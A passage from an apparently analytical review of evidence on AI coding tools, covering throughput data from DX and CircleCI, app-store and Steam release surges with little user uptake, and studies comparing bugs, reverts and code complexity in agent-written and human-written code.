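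But this before-and-after comparison has no control group of companies that didn't adopt AI, so the 7.76% includes the effect of whatever else changed over the period. The study also leaves out companies where AI use never took off, perhaps because the tools didn't help there. DX also describes its measure inconsistently. Noda says in the interview that the study used plain counts of pull requests, while DX's *AI's impact on engineering velocity is more modest than expected* names TrueThroughput, a proprietary count that weights each pull request by size and complexity. Splitting work into smaller pull requests would inflate the weighted count less.

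DX sells tools for finding out where engineers lose time, and a small gain from AI gives customers a reason to look, so DX has no obvious commercial interest in reporting a large gain. Atlassian, which makes the Jira task tracker, bought DX for a billion dollars, according to Circei.

One reason for the small gain is that developers spend only about 14% of their time coding, according to a study that Brian Houck, the interviewer, published at Microsoft. Houck also finds that developers now produce about 40% more pull requests per hour of hands-on coding. If each pull request still needs the same amount of other work, coding falls from 14 hours in every 100 to 10, and output rises by about 4%. If developers put all the saved time back into coding and the other work doesn't grow, output rises by 40%. The measured gain of 7.76% is much closer to the first case. Noda guesses that people spread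 the saved time over everything they do, and spend some of it supervising and checking the AI's work.

### Builds on CircleCI

CircleCI automatically builds and tests code for software teams, a service called *continuous integration*. Each time a developer pushes code, it runs one or more sequences of checks, called *workflows*. Runs on a *feature branch* test work in progress, while runs on the *main branch* usually test code that is about to go live. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much new work reaches the main branch.

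CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. The company repeated the analysis with more than 20 million workflows from March 2026. The table gives the change in daily workflow runs from a year earlier.

| Teams | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median, September 2025 | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile, September 2025 | +49% | +1% |
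| 95th percentile, September 2025 | +85% | +26% |
| Median, March 2026 | +7.7% | 0% |

The typical team tested more code but merged no more of it into the main branch. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that the gains from agents get lost around code review. CircleCI also found that only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded in September 2025, the lowest share in over five years. By March 2026 the share had risen to 76.7%, still below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. These failures happen before the code reaches users, so they are a sign of extra work, not of worse software in use.

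The report's headline figure is a 59% increase in average daily workflows, but the median team's total grew by only 4%. The average is high because a few organisations run far more workflows than the rest. The busiest ran about 136,000 a day, roughly ten times as many as the busiest one the year before.

The number of workflow runs doesn't measure deployments or even code changes. An agent that pushes code, fails the tests and tries again four times adds five runs. Busy organisations also start many runs on a timer or from other programs. According to CircleCI's second report of 2026, code pushes triggered only 68% of runs among the 20 organisations with the most main-branch activity, whose runs rose by 72% in a year. CircleCI also doesn't record who used AI, but compares one year with the next and attributes the difference to AI.

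CircleCI argues that about 1 team in 20 has learned to turn faster coding into shipped software. *More code, less delivery* objects that the average run in this top group lasts six seconds, which is hardly long enough to build and test a real program, so some of these runs may be trivial automated jobs.

The second report also describes a widening gap, with the top 5% of teams going from eight times the median team's main-branch activity to nine times. But the "eight times" is based on earlier figures of 1.7 and 13.4 runs a day, which the first report gives for all branches combined, so the gap may not have widened.

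CircleCI has more to gain from its conclusion than DX does. It says testing has become the bottleneck, and both its reports end by promoting its own products for faster testing. The consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the first. The median figures are still useful, because they are less favourable to AI than the headline figure and a few very large companies can't skew them.

### Reports of extreme gains

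Some companies report much larger increases. The number of changes Spotify merged into its main branch each month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). That figure doesn't separate new features from automated maintenance, which Spotify also expanded. The company responded to the increase by reviewing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back bad changes.

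Anthropic reports the steepest rise, in a passage that Coelho quotes. It merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, about twelve times as many. The company also replaced Git with its own version-control system, Scion, because Git couldn't keep up with its agents. Riggins responded by asking what all the changes were for.

Anthropic also reported in a securities filing that its daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). This measure leaves out the cost of running the agents and how much customers received. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a 741% rise in lines of code went with a 20% rise in releases, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether its own ratio was better or worse. Anthropic sells the tool that wrote the code,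 and it wrote the filing for prospective investors.

Rewrites of whole programs have a clearer end point, since the new version has to do what the old one did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, or roughly 49,000 lines a day, which is faster than a person could type. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own tool.

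A port like this is unusually suitable for AI because the old code specifies in full what the new program should do, and an agent can repeatedly check its work against the old behaviour. A team building a new product has neither advantage and must first find out what its customers want. The 11 days spent on the port also don't include the years of decisions already built into the old code, and a port by itself gives users no new features.

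GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At the salary in DORA's calculator, a team of five would cost $880,000 for a year. The engineer's three and a half months and the AI bill come to about $170,000, before counting the supporting team's time. Even if that time doubled the total, the project would have cost much less than a year of work by a team of five.

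But the saving depends on the engineer's estimate of what the work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. GitHub might also never have given a whole team a year for a rewrite. In that case, AI made it worth doing a project the company would otherwise have skipped, and the gain is the new version's value to GitHub minus its cost, not the $880,000.

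## New software reaching the public, and whether it is used

Rewriting an existing program doesn't give the public anything new to install. App stores and similar catalogues record when a program first appears, and many also record how much people use it. Researchers can use these records to check for coding gains without relying on commits, pull requests or company accounts.

### The missing-software argument

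Mike Judge's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) used this kind of check to challenge claims about AI coding tools. Judge had adopted the tools early and believed they made the work about 25% faster, but reconsidered after METR's first trial found that AI had slowed developers down when they thought it had sped them up. Judge's own records were too few to show any statistically significant effect.

Judge then asked where the *shovelware* was, meaning cheap software made in bulk. Judge argued that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online store for PC games, and a surge of new phone apps and websites. Judge's charts showed no surge. The AI critic Gary Marcus had made a similar point in autumn 2024, arguing that a very large gain should leave visible evidence. Marcus thought the evidence pointed to modest improvements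 rather than a tenfold gain.

The argument depends on several assumptions. A large gain in coding has to make software much cheaper to produce, people have to want more software than they already have, and the extra programs have to appear where someone counts them. The first assumption is doubtful if much of a gain in coding disappears before release, as it did in the study by Demirer and colleagues. The research lab Answer.AI stated the second in *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) and looked for an effect in PyPI, the main public library of Python packages (pieces of code that other programmers can install and reuse). An early March version of the post found no visible break in PyPI's growth after ChatGPT appeared. The few recent spikes in new packages came from spam and malware.

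Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, objected that much of Judge's data ended around March or April 2025, just when Searls thought the tools became useful. Counts of new iPhone and iPad apps support the objection. According to Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), new iOS apps fell from 491,000 in 2020 to 424,000 in 2023, the fewest since 2012, and recovered only to 448,000 in 2024. Autocomplete and chatbots had been available for most of that time. The number jumped to 557,000 in 2025, so the rise Judge was looking for had probably begun by the time the essay came out.

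### What the counts did next

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four catalogues up to May 2026. For Apple's and Google's stores, they used weekly snapshots of nearly every app on sale. A list of the apps available today would leave out those that have since disappeared, so it would undercount new apps in past years and overstate recent growth.

| Catalogue | Earlier pace, new programs a month | Latest pace | Timing |
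|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April 2026) | Sharp rise in 2025, faster still in 2026 |
| Google Play (Android apps) | Over 120,000 (mid-2020), about 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (mid-2026) | Long decline stopped in early 2025 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (mid-2026) | Growth began in 2024 |
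| SourceForge (mostly desktop software) | Not rising | No acceleration | No visible change |

The Chrome figures began to rise before agents existed. Demirer and colleagues suggest that autocomplete may have been enough to speed up the writing of extensions, which are small programs. They attribute the lack of change on SourceForge, an older site, to developers there using AI less. Another possible explanation is that people starting a new project now rarely choose SourceForge, whether or not they use AI.

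Estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower also show a surge on Apple's store. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that, by the firm's estimates, new iOS apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800, up 84% from a year earlier. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) puts Sensor Tower's figure for the first half of 2026 at about 560,000, double the number in the same period of 2025. That leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, or 108,000 a month, close to the 100,000 that Demirer and colleagues found for April.

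The trackers' figures differ more for Google Play. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) reports Appfigures' estimate that releases on the two stores together were up 104% in the first part of April 2026, compared with 89% for iOS alone. Google Play's releases must therefore have more than doubled, whereas Demirer and colleagues show a modest recovery. Google removes many more apps than the other stores do, which makes its data noisy, and Appfigures' estimate covers only part of a month.

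Public activity on GitHub also rose well above its trend from early 2025, as Claude Code's share of commits began to grow. Demirer and colleagues plotted the pull requests merged and new repositories created each month, excluding forks (copies of existing projects). Both series had followed a roughly straight line from 2019 to 2024. Pull requests rose further above the line than repositories did, which fits the pattern of gains shrinking at later stages.

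The timing makes AI the most likely cause of the break, but an extrapolated trend is a weak estimate of what would have happened without AI. Counts of new repositories also overstate the number of new projects. Demirer and colleagues found signs, while assembling their sample, that many repositories and some accounts existed only because someone was trying out a coding tool. They excluded such users from their developer-level estimates, but the GitHub-wide totals still include their repositories.

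Counts on PyPI may have changed in the same way. In April 2026, a month after publishing its sceptical post, Answer.AI added an update that began by acknowledging that "something changed". The argument that new software was missing had relied on flat counts, but by spring 2026 counts in the largest app stores were no longer flat.

### Games on Steam through November 2026

Growth in new releases picked up later on Steam than in the app stores. SteamDB, an independent site that tracks the store, counted about 15% more new games in 2025 than in 2024, a slower rise than the year before. 3DM's *steam上半年发布游戏已超1.2万 连续7年刷新记录* (2026), a Chinese report on SteamDB's data, gives 12,122 new games in 2026 by 3 July, up 27% from 9,581 by the same date in 2025.

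New game releases on Steam rose from 2,887 in September 2026 to 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). The November figure alone exceeds the total for 2016. Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026) gives a total of 30,527 by 4 December, 44% above the 21,167 released in all of 2025.

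Steam asks developers to disclose their use of generative AI, so its data are better evidence of the cause than the app stores' data. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports SteamDB figures showing AI disclosures on 2,215 of 18,409 games in 2024, 4,677 of 21,170 in 2025, and 12,311 of 29,554 in 2026 by about the start of December. The number of games without a disclosure rose much less, from 16,194 to 16,493 to 17,243. Games that disclose AI therefore account for about 91% of the increase since 2025. An independent analysis, reported in GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*, put their share of the growth in monthly releases at 60% to 90%.

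These disclosures don't measure the use of coding assistants, however. Output Lag explains that the form covers AI-generated content that players see or hear, such as art, voices and text, but not tools that developers use behind the scenes. Even a single AI-made texture requires a disclosure, but AI-written code does not. The growth may owe as much to AI-generated art as to AI-written code. Publishing on Steam was already cheap, at $100 per game.

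Only 1,925 (17%) of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released in November ever had more than ten people playing at once, according to a count by Alinea Analytics quoted by GamesRadar+. About half of the 11,127 were demos and add-ons, so the share for full games may differ.

Sales figures are consistent with this. Indie Tooling reports that Steam took an estimated $11.1 billion in the first half of 2026, up 14.5%, but that the share from games released in the same year fell from 27% to 21%. These figures imply that revenue from new games fell from about $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion, while the number of new games rose by about a quarter. A single big hit could change the direction of that result in any half-year. Typical earnings had been falling since long before coding agents. A study cited by Indie Tooling found that the median game's revenue had fallen for 12 straight years. It estimates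 that a typical 2016 release earned around $15,000 and the median 2026 release about $1,728, although the newest games have had less time to sell.

### Following each month's new apps

Demirer and colleagues tested whether people used the new apps. They grouped apps by the month they first appeared, leaving out those from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled. They then followed each group for three months and added up the use of all its apps. The fixed period matters because an app from 2024 has had far longer to gather users than one from 2026.

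Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the study counted user ratings for iOS apps. For Android it used the lower end of Google's published download ranges, and for Chrome it used each extension's peak number of users. If new apps had stayed as popular on average as before, a month with twice as many of them would have had twice as much total use.

Total use did not rise in any of the three stores. Ratings of new iOS apps and downloads of new Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell quickly, but they were already falling before agents arrived.

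Demirer and colleagues also measured the share of new apps and extensions that had almost no audience after three months. On iOS, the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, and the share of Android apps with few downloads rose less.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought no large benefit to consumers. New hits would have raised total use, and so would many niche apps with a few users each, which is how cheaper AI-written books appear to have benefited readers on Amazon. New apps could also have helped without raising total use, if people switched to ones that suited them better. The researchers reject this possibility too, because those apps would have gathered at least a modest audience.

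That last step is too strong, because a smaller share of more apps can still be a larger number. The share of new iOS apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number reaching ten would stay the same if releases rose by half. Sensor Tower's count of releases rose by 84% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If the 14% applies to that quarter, about 23% more new apps reached ten ratings than a year earlier. Some consumers may therefore have gained a better choice, even though about 94% of the additional apps would have fallen short of ten ratings.

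Ratings and downloads are also rough measures of value. Most users never rate an app, and an app that a teacher builds for one class can be valuable with no ratings. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a boom in the use of new apps than against any benefit from them.

### Why so few people use the new apps

Many of the additional apps may be poor. A coding agent can produce an app that works well enough to publish, but the developer still has to find out what people want, test the app on them and keep improving it. Lower costs also make it worthwhile to publish ideas that developers would once have dropped. Both effects increase the number of apps while lowering their average quality.

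Limited user attention would produce the same figures. People find apps through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and these channels don't grow with the number of apps. If users' time is fixed, a hundred good new apps will take users from other apps and leave total use unchanged. Total use will also be unchanged if the new apps are worthless and nobody uses them. Apps that developers would have made anyway lose users only in the first case, but nobody can identify those apps in the data, and Demirer and colleagues accept that they can't tell the explanations apart.

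Total app downloads suggest that limited attention is at least part of the explanation. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that App Store downloads rose by only 2% in the half-year when the number of new apps doubled. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*, cites Sensor Tower's figure of 37.6 billion downloads worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 0.1% more than a year earlier. These totals include old apps, so they show how little growth in downloads was available to new ones. On Steam, by contrast, spending grew strongly and went to older games, which is harder to explain by a shortage of customers.

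Removals by the stores distort the counts. SteamDB's total for 2025 fell from 21,404 in July 2026, when 3DM reported it, to 21,167 in December, probably because some games had left the store. The lower total makes later growth look slightly faster. Removals can have a larger effect on measured use. An app that a store deletes after a week can't gather three months of downloads, so a stricter store would have lower measured use even if developers' work had not changed. Weekly snapshots can also miss an app that is added and removed between them.

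Stores can delay new software as well as remove it. Output Lag reports that Valve, which owns Steam, cancelled its February 2027 festival of game demos after a jump in submissions caused "significant delays" in its reviews. Developers signing up for the first time also had to wait longer. Like engineers who review AI-written pull requests, Valve's reviewers have more work to check, and monthly counts of new releases now depend partly on how fast Valve reviews them.

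The change in who makes apps matters most for the question of productivity. TechSpot reported in July 2026 that the App Store's surge came mainly from people with little or no coding experience, whereas professional developers had driven its earlier boom. Many newcomers use services such as Replit and Bolt.new, which build an app from a plain-language description. Many probably also lack experience in design, testing and marketing, which would help explain why so few people use their apps.

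The developer-level estimates also point to newcomers as a source of the new apps. Among established developers on GitHub, interactive agents were associated with about 20% more releases, while the number of new iOS apps doubled. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a release can be an update and much open-source software never enters an app store, but newcomers could account for much of the gap. The flood of software that Judge described did arrive, and it is largely shovelware. It is strong evidence that AI has made publishing software easier, but it shows little about how much faster experienced programmers work.

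Some of the surge may also reflect demand for AI. Developers have been writing apps that use a chatbot or an image generator for a specific purpose, and they might have done so without faster coding tools. 吳 reports that revenue from generative AI apps rose 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which gives developers a reason to enter that market.

### Software that no store lists

The largest gap in these counts is business software. A bank's payment system or a hospital's scheduling tool never appears in an app store, and neither does most software that companies sell by subscription through a website. Demirer and colleagues say the most important part of the industry missing from their data is software for businesses and for internal use. If AI mainly helps firms build such programs, store counts could stay flat while output rises.

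Counts of new programs also leave out improvements to existing ones. If the maker of an established app used AI to add ten features in a year instead of five, the number of new apps would not change. Much professional work goes into existing products, so the stores' counts are least useful for measuring the programmers whose productivity firms most want to know.

Easier coding may even take users away from app stores. Someone who needs an unusual calculator can now ask an agent to build one and run it at home without publishing it. A firm can likewise replace a small tool that it used to rent. Both would lower the recorded use of public software while giving people programs that suit them better, and software catalogues can't track how often this happens.

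The results on use may change with time. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data after the launch of the first agents, and many apps improve over several versions as their makers learn from users. Three months after launch is early to judge an app, although the late-2026 Steam figures do not yet show audiences catching up with supply.

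## Defects per change in AI-written and human-written code

Most of the new apps found few users, but the extra code in established projects goes into programs that people already rely on. If AI-written code contains more bugs, fixing them will use up some of the time that AI saves. Researchers who compare individual changes by agents and by people mostly find the agents' changes no more likely to cause bugs. Those who follow whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool mostly find that the code becomes harder to maintain.

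### Tracing a bug back to its cause

Developers don't know when they have written a bug, so project records contain no list of faulty commits. Researchers work backwards from bug fixes, usually with SZZ, a method named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. They search a project's history for commits that fix bugs, typically by looking for words such as "fix" or "crash" in the descriptions. For each line that a fix changed or deleted, they use Git to find the last commit that touched it before the fix, and label that earlier commit *bug-inducing*.

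Suppose a developer adds an invoice export in March, and one line wrongly puts the month before the day in dates. A colleague corrects the line in June. Git shows that the line dates from the March commit, so SZZ labels that commit bug-inducing. If an agent wrote that commit, the bug is attributed to the agent.

The method identifies the wrong commit when someone edits the line after the bug was introduced but before it was fixed. If another developer re-indented the file in April, Git shows the April commit as the line's last change, even though it didn't affect how the program runs. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes newer versions of SZZ that skip changes to comments and formatting, as well as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

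SZZ also misses bugs caused by missing code. If the export crashes for customers with no invoices because nobody wrote a check for that case, the fix only adds lines, so there is no old line to trace. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial project histories with known answers. In the 14 histories where the fix only added code, no tool returned a cause. PyDriller, one of the four tools, got 161 histories right. A rule that always picked the project's second commit got 160 right, though only 97 of them were the same. The researchers designed the histories to isolate particular difficulties, so these scores don't show how often SZZ fails on real projects.

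For real projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites an earlier test in which PyDriller found 67% of the known bug-inducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced bugs. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 10 of every 100 human changes and 20 of every 100 AI changes cause a bug. A tool with this accuracy, making mistakes equally often on both groups, would flag about 17 of the human changes and 23 of the AI ones, so the AI bug rate would look about a third higher instead of twice as high.

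SZZ also misses bugs that nobody has fixed and errors that the author repaired before committing. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the full working record of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, its own tests caught an error in that code before any commit. Studies of commits count only the errors that get past such tests. These are the errors that can reach users, but the studies leave out the time spent finding and fixing the others.

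### Agents' changes and people's changes

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used PyDriller to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. They drew both groups from the same projects and periods, dividing each project's time with agents into four equal parts. In every part, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests contained a bug-inducing commit, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was very small. Given PyDriller's accuracy, this is reasonable evidence that the agents' merged changes were not much worse than people's, but not that they were better.

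The agents' bug-inducing rate fell between the second and third parts. The researchers suggest that the tools improved or that reviewers learned what to look for. People had also had less time to find and fix bugs in the later changes, which lowers the measured rate.

Khosravani and Mockus applied a cruder version of SZZ to more than 60 million bug fixes in their census of 180 million repositories. For each fix by a person, they checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file, then compared how often this happened with AI's share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, its commits would precede 30% of the fixes by chance. The measured share for Claude Code was 0.33 times what chance predicts, or about 10% in this example. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding agent.

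These ratios probably make AI-written code look better than it is. They count only fixes by people, so they leave out bugs that agents repair, and agents do a lot of repair work. Bug-fix words appeared in the descriptions of 55% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. Agents and people also probably commit in runs, so the commit before a person's commit would usually be by a person, whether or not the later commit is a fix. A fairer baseline would be how often AI commits come before human commits that are not fixes.

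Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether AI or a person had caused the bug. But the methods attributed only 2.0% and 1.1% of the cases to AI, or about seven and four, so the agreement is almost entirely on bugs in human code.

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for *breaking changes*, which can stop other code from working. Renaming a function, for example, breaks every program that still calls it by the old name. Their detector compared Python code before and after each patch (a commit's changes to one file) and searched for 17 patterns, such as removed functions. It found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by humans. Two of the authors checked 94 of the detections by hand;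 one confirmed 90 and the other 88.

The detector can't tell whether anything actually broke, or whether the developer meant to make the change. Maintainers who remove an outdated function on purpose would raise the human rate without having made a mistake. The agents' advantage also depends on the type of work:

| Type of task | Agent patches with a potential breaking change | Human patches with a potential breaking change |
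|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

If these five types of task each made up a fifth of the patches, the agents' rate would be 5.2% and people's would be 4.7%. The overall result therefore depends heavily on which tasks agents were given. Refactoring is not meant to change a program's behaviour, so agents' higher rate on it is a reason for reviewers to check that work more closely.

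### Ninety days after merging

A *revert* is a commit that undoes an earlier change. It is a clearer sign of trouble than a bug traced back to a change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

| Author of the pull request | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, all pull requests |
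|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex's and Devin's rates differed from people's by more than chance would explain. Codex accounts for about three-quarters of the agents' merged pull requests, so an average across all agents would mostly describe Codex. Its low rate may come from easier work, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that its pull requests had fewer commits and comments than other agents' and merged faster.

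Some of the gap may also reflect differences between projects, because the human pull requests came from 810 projects and more than half of the agents' merged ones came from projects outside that group. Kraishan searched for revert messages in all later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, which could pick up reverts of other people's changes and may explain why the human rate of 11.5% is so high. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, developers reverted 1.6% of human commits in projects that used Claude Code and 1.1% of Claude Code's. For OpenHands, the rates were 1.0% for people and 1.4% for the agent.

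For each pull request, Kraishan counted the commits to the most-changed file in the 90 days after merging, and found a negligible difference between Claude Code and people. Kraishan's measure of code churn divides this count by the length of the pull request. Claude Code's median churn was much lower, at 0.5 commits per 100 lines against 5.3 for people, but its pull requests were almost ten times as long. At the median lengths, these rates come to about 2.5 and 2.8 commits.

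By contrast, Popescu and colleagues found in a study of about 110,000 pull requests that projects kept less of the code written by agents than of the code written by people, and changed it more afterwards, according to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. The results on churn therefore depend on how it is defined and which code is sampled, and don't yet show whose code churns more.

### Whole projects after adopting Cursor

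Comparing changes one at a time can't show how they affect a project as they accumulate. *Technical debt* is developers' term for the future work that a quick solution creates. The hurried developer who copied the export code into three other screens left extra work for the next developer.

A study by He and colleagues estimated this kind of drawback in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Most of the projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer. The researchers ran SonarQube every month on the code of these projects and the matched comparison projects until August 2025.

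After adopting Cursor, projects added 29% more lines on average, mostly because of a burst in the first two months. In the first month, they added three to five times as many lines as they would have without Cursor and made 55% more commits. Averaged over all the months after adoption, commits rose by an insignificant 3%. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and both were still higher six months after adoption.

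Bigger programs usually have more warnings, so He and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounted for changes in each project's size and speed over time. In that analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that code written with Cursor was harder to follow even for its length.

The second analysis also estimated that doubling a project's complexity cut the lines it added the following month by about 39%, and that doubling its warnings cut them by about a third. (The paper gives 64.5% and 50.3%, but its coefficients imply those figures for the gain from halving complexity or warnings.) At that rate, the measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce the next month's new code by about 22%, which is too little to explain why the speed gain disappeared. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300%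 to cancel the gain, or warnings by roughly 500%.

The researchers think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated with its mistakes and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. This only weakly supports the explanation, because any month with a settings edit has at least one commit and is therefore more active than average. The researchers also considered whether the projects had gone quiet, as many open-source projects do. When they kept only months with at least ten commits, the effects were smaller but followed the same pattern.

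If developers did stop using Cursor, that would help explain why its effect on complexity lasted. Complex code stays in a project until someone simplifies it, whereas the speed gain depends on continued use.

### Whole projects after adopting agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, whose three authors also worked on the Cursor study, used nearly the same design to study projects with at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 of these projects, and another 117 had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor or Copilot. In the table, "ns" means not statistically significant.

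| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (ns) | +36% | +3% (ns) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (ns) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (ns) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7% (ns) | +8% (ns) | −1% (ns) |

The paper's headline figures, an 18% rise in warnings and a 39% rise in complexity, are approximate averages of the two agent groups.

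In projects where the agent was the first AI tool, commits more than doubled and lines added more than tripled in the first month. Unlike the gain with Cursor, this one lasted, and projects were still adding at least 49% more lines six months later. In projects that already had an AI editor, commits rose by 16% to 28% at first and then fell. By the sixth month, commits were about 35% lower than expected and lines added about 61% lower.

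The researchers suggest that projects with AI editors had already gained most of what AI could offer them. These projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and may have reviewed agents' work more strictly. The estimates for this group are the least reliable in the study because the group had only 73 comparison projects. The projects with AI editors were already significantly more complex than the comparison projects two months before the agents arrived, so something else may have caused part of the rise in complexity. The researchers call these early differences "concerning", but not common enough to show a clear break in parallel trends.

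*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that did not. It measured the density of *architectural smells*, which are signs of poor structure such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. The density was 6.7% lower after adoption, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Density can fall because there are fewer smells or because the code grew faster than they did, so this result is compatible with a rise in total complexity.

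### Duplication and vendors' counts

None of the three groups in the table had a significant rise in duplicated code. SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements or 100 tokens repeat in a row, so it would often miss cases where an agent writes a new version of a function the project already has. Huang and colleagues, cited by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, did find more redundant code in agents' pull requests than in people's.

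Companies that sell tools for checking code have published less favourable figures. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, counted 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 pull requests, according to Ferdous and colleagues. Some of these issues may be matters of style, and a higher count helps CodeRabbit sell its product. GitClear, which sells analysis of code histories, warned, based on 2023 data, that Copilot was putting "downward pressure" on code quality. Kraishan did not find the surge in churn that early commentary had predicted, at least within 90 days.

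### How agents can write safer changes and leave harder code

Agents and people do different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests most often concerned documentation, updates to outside software that the project uses, and tests. Documentation changes can't crash a program. The mix also varies with how developers use an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found that 45% of Devin's pull requests added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of its direct commits. Studies of pull requests and studies of commits can therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent.

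Most bug comparisons also include only merged code. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, 77% of agents' closed pull requests had been merged, compared with about 85% of people's. If reviewers rejected the worst submissions, they rejected a larger share of the agents' work, so the merged code looks better than what the agents submitted. Comparing merged code is still right for measuring the risk to users, but it leaves out the reviewers' effort.

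The total number of bugs can also rise even when each change is less likely to introduce one. If a project goes from 100 merged changes a month to 150, and the share that introduce a bug falls from 5% to 4%, its maintainers have six bugs a month to fix instead of five. Total complexity and warnings grow in the same way. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites earlier research on human-written code, which found that technical debt accumulates mainly when developers add new code.

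Warnings and complexity are also not the same as bugs, and developers designed complexity scores for human readers. If agents do more of the later maintenance, code that people find hard to follow may create less extra work than the scores suggest. But if people still have to review and repair it, that work may come long after Kraishan's 90-day follow-up.

Kraishan and Mazloomzadeh et al. also studied more popular projects, with more than 100 stars, while the Cursor and agent-adoption studies included any with at least ten. More popular projects probably have more reviewers to catch bad changes, so the reassuring results on bugs may apply most to well-staffed teams, and the results on complexity to small ones.

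A fairer test would give agents and people the same tasks. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) describes a plan for one but has no results yet. The researchers will take closed issues from a dataset of 450 mature open-source projects, restore the code to its state before the fix, and have agents write their own fixes using three models. They will compare the technical debt in the agents' versions and the human ones, and track how it grows over successive releases.

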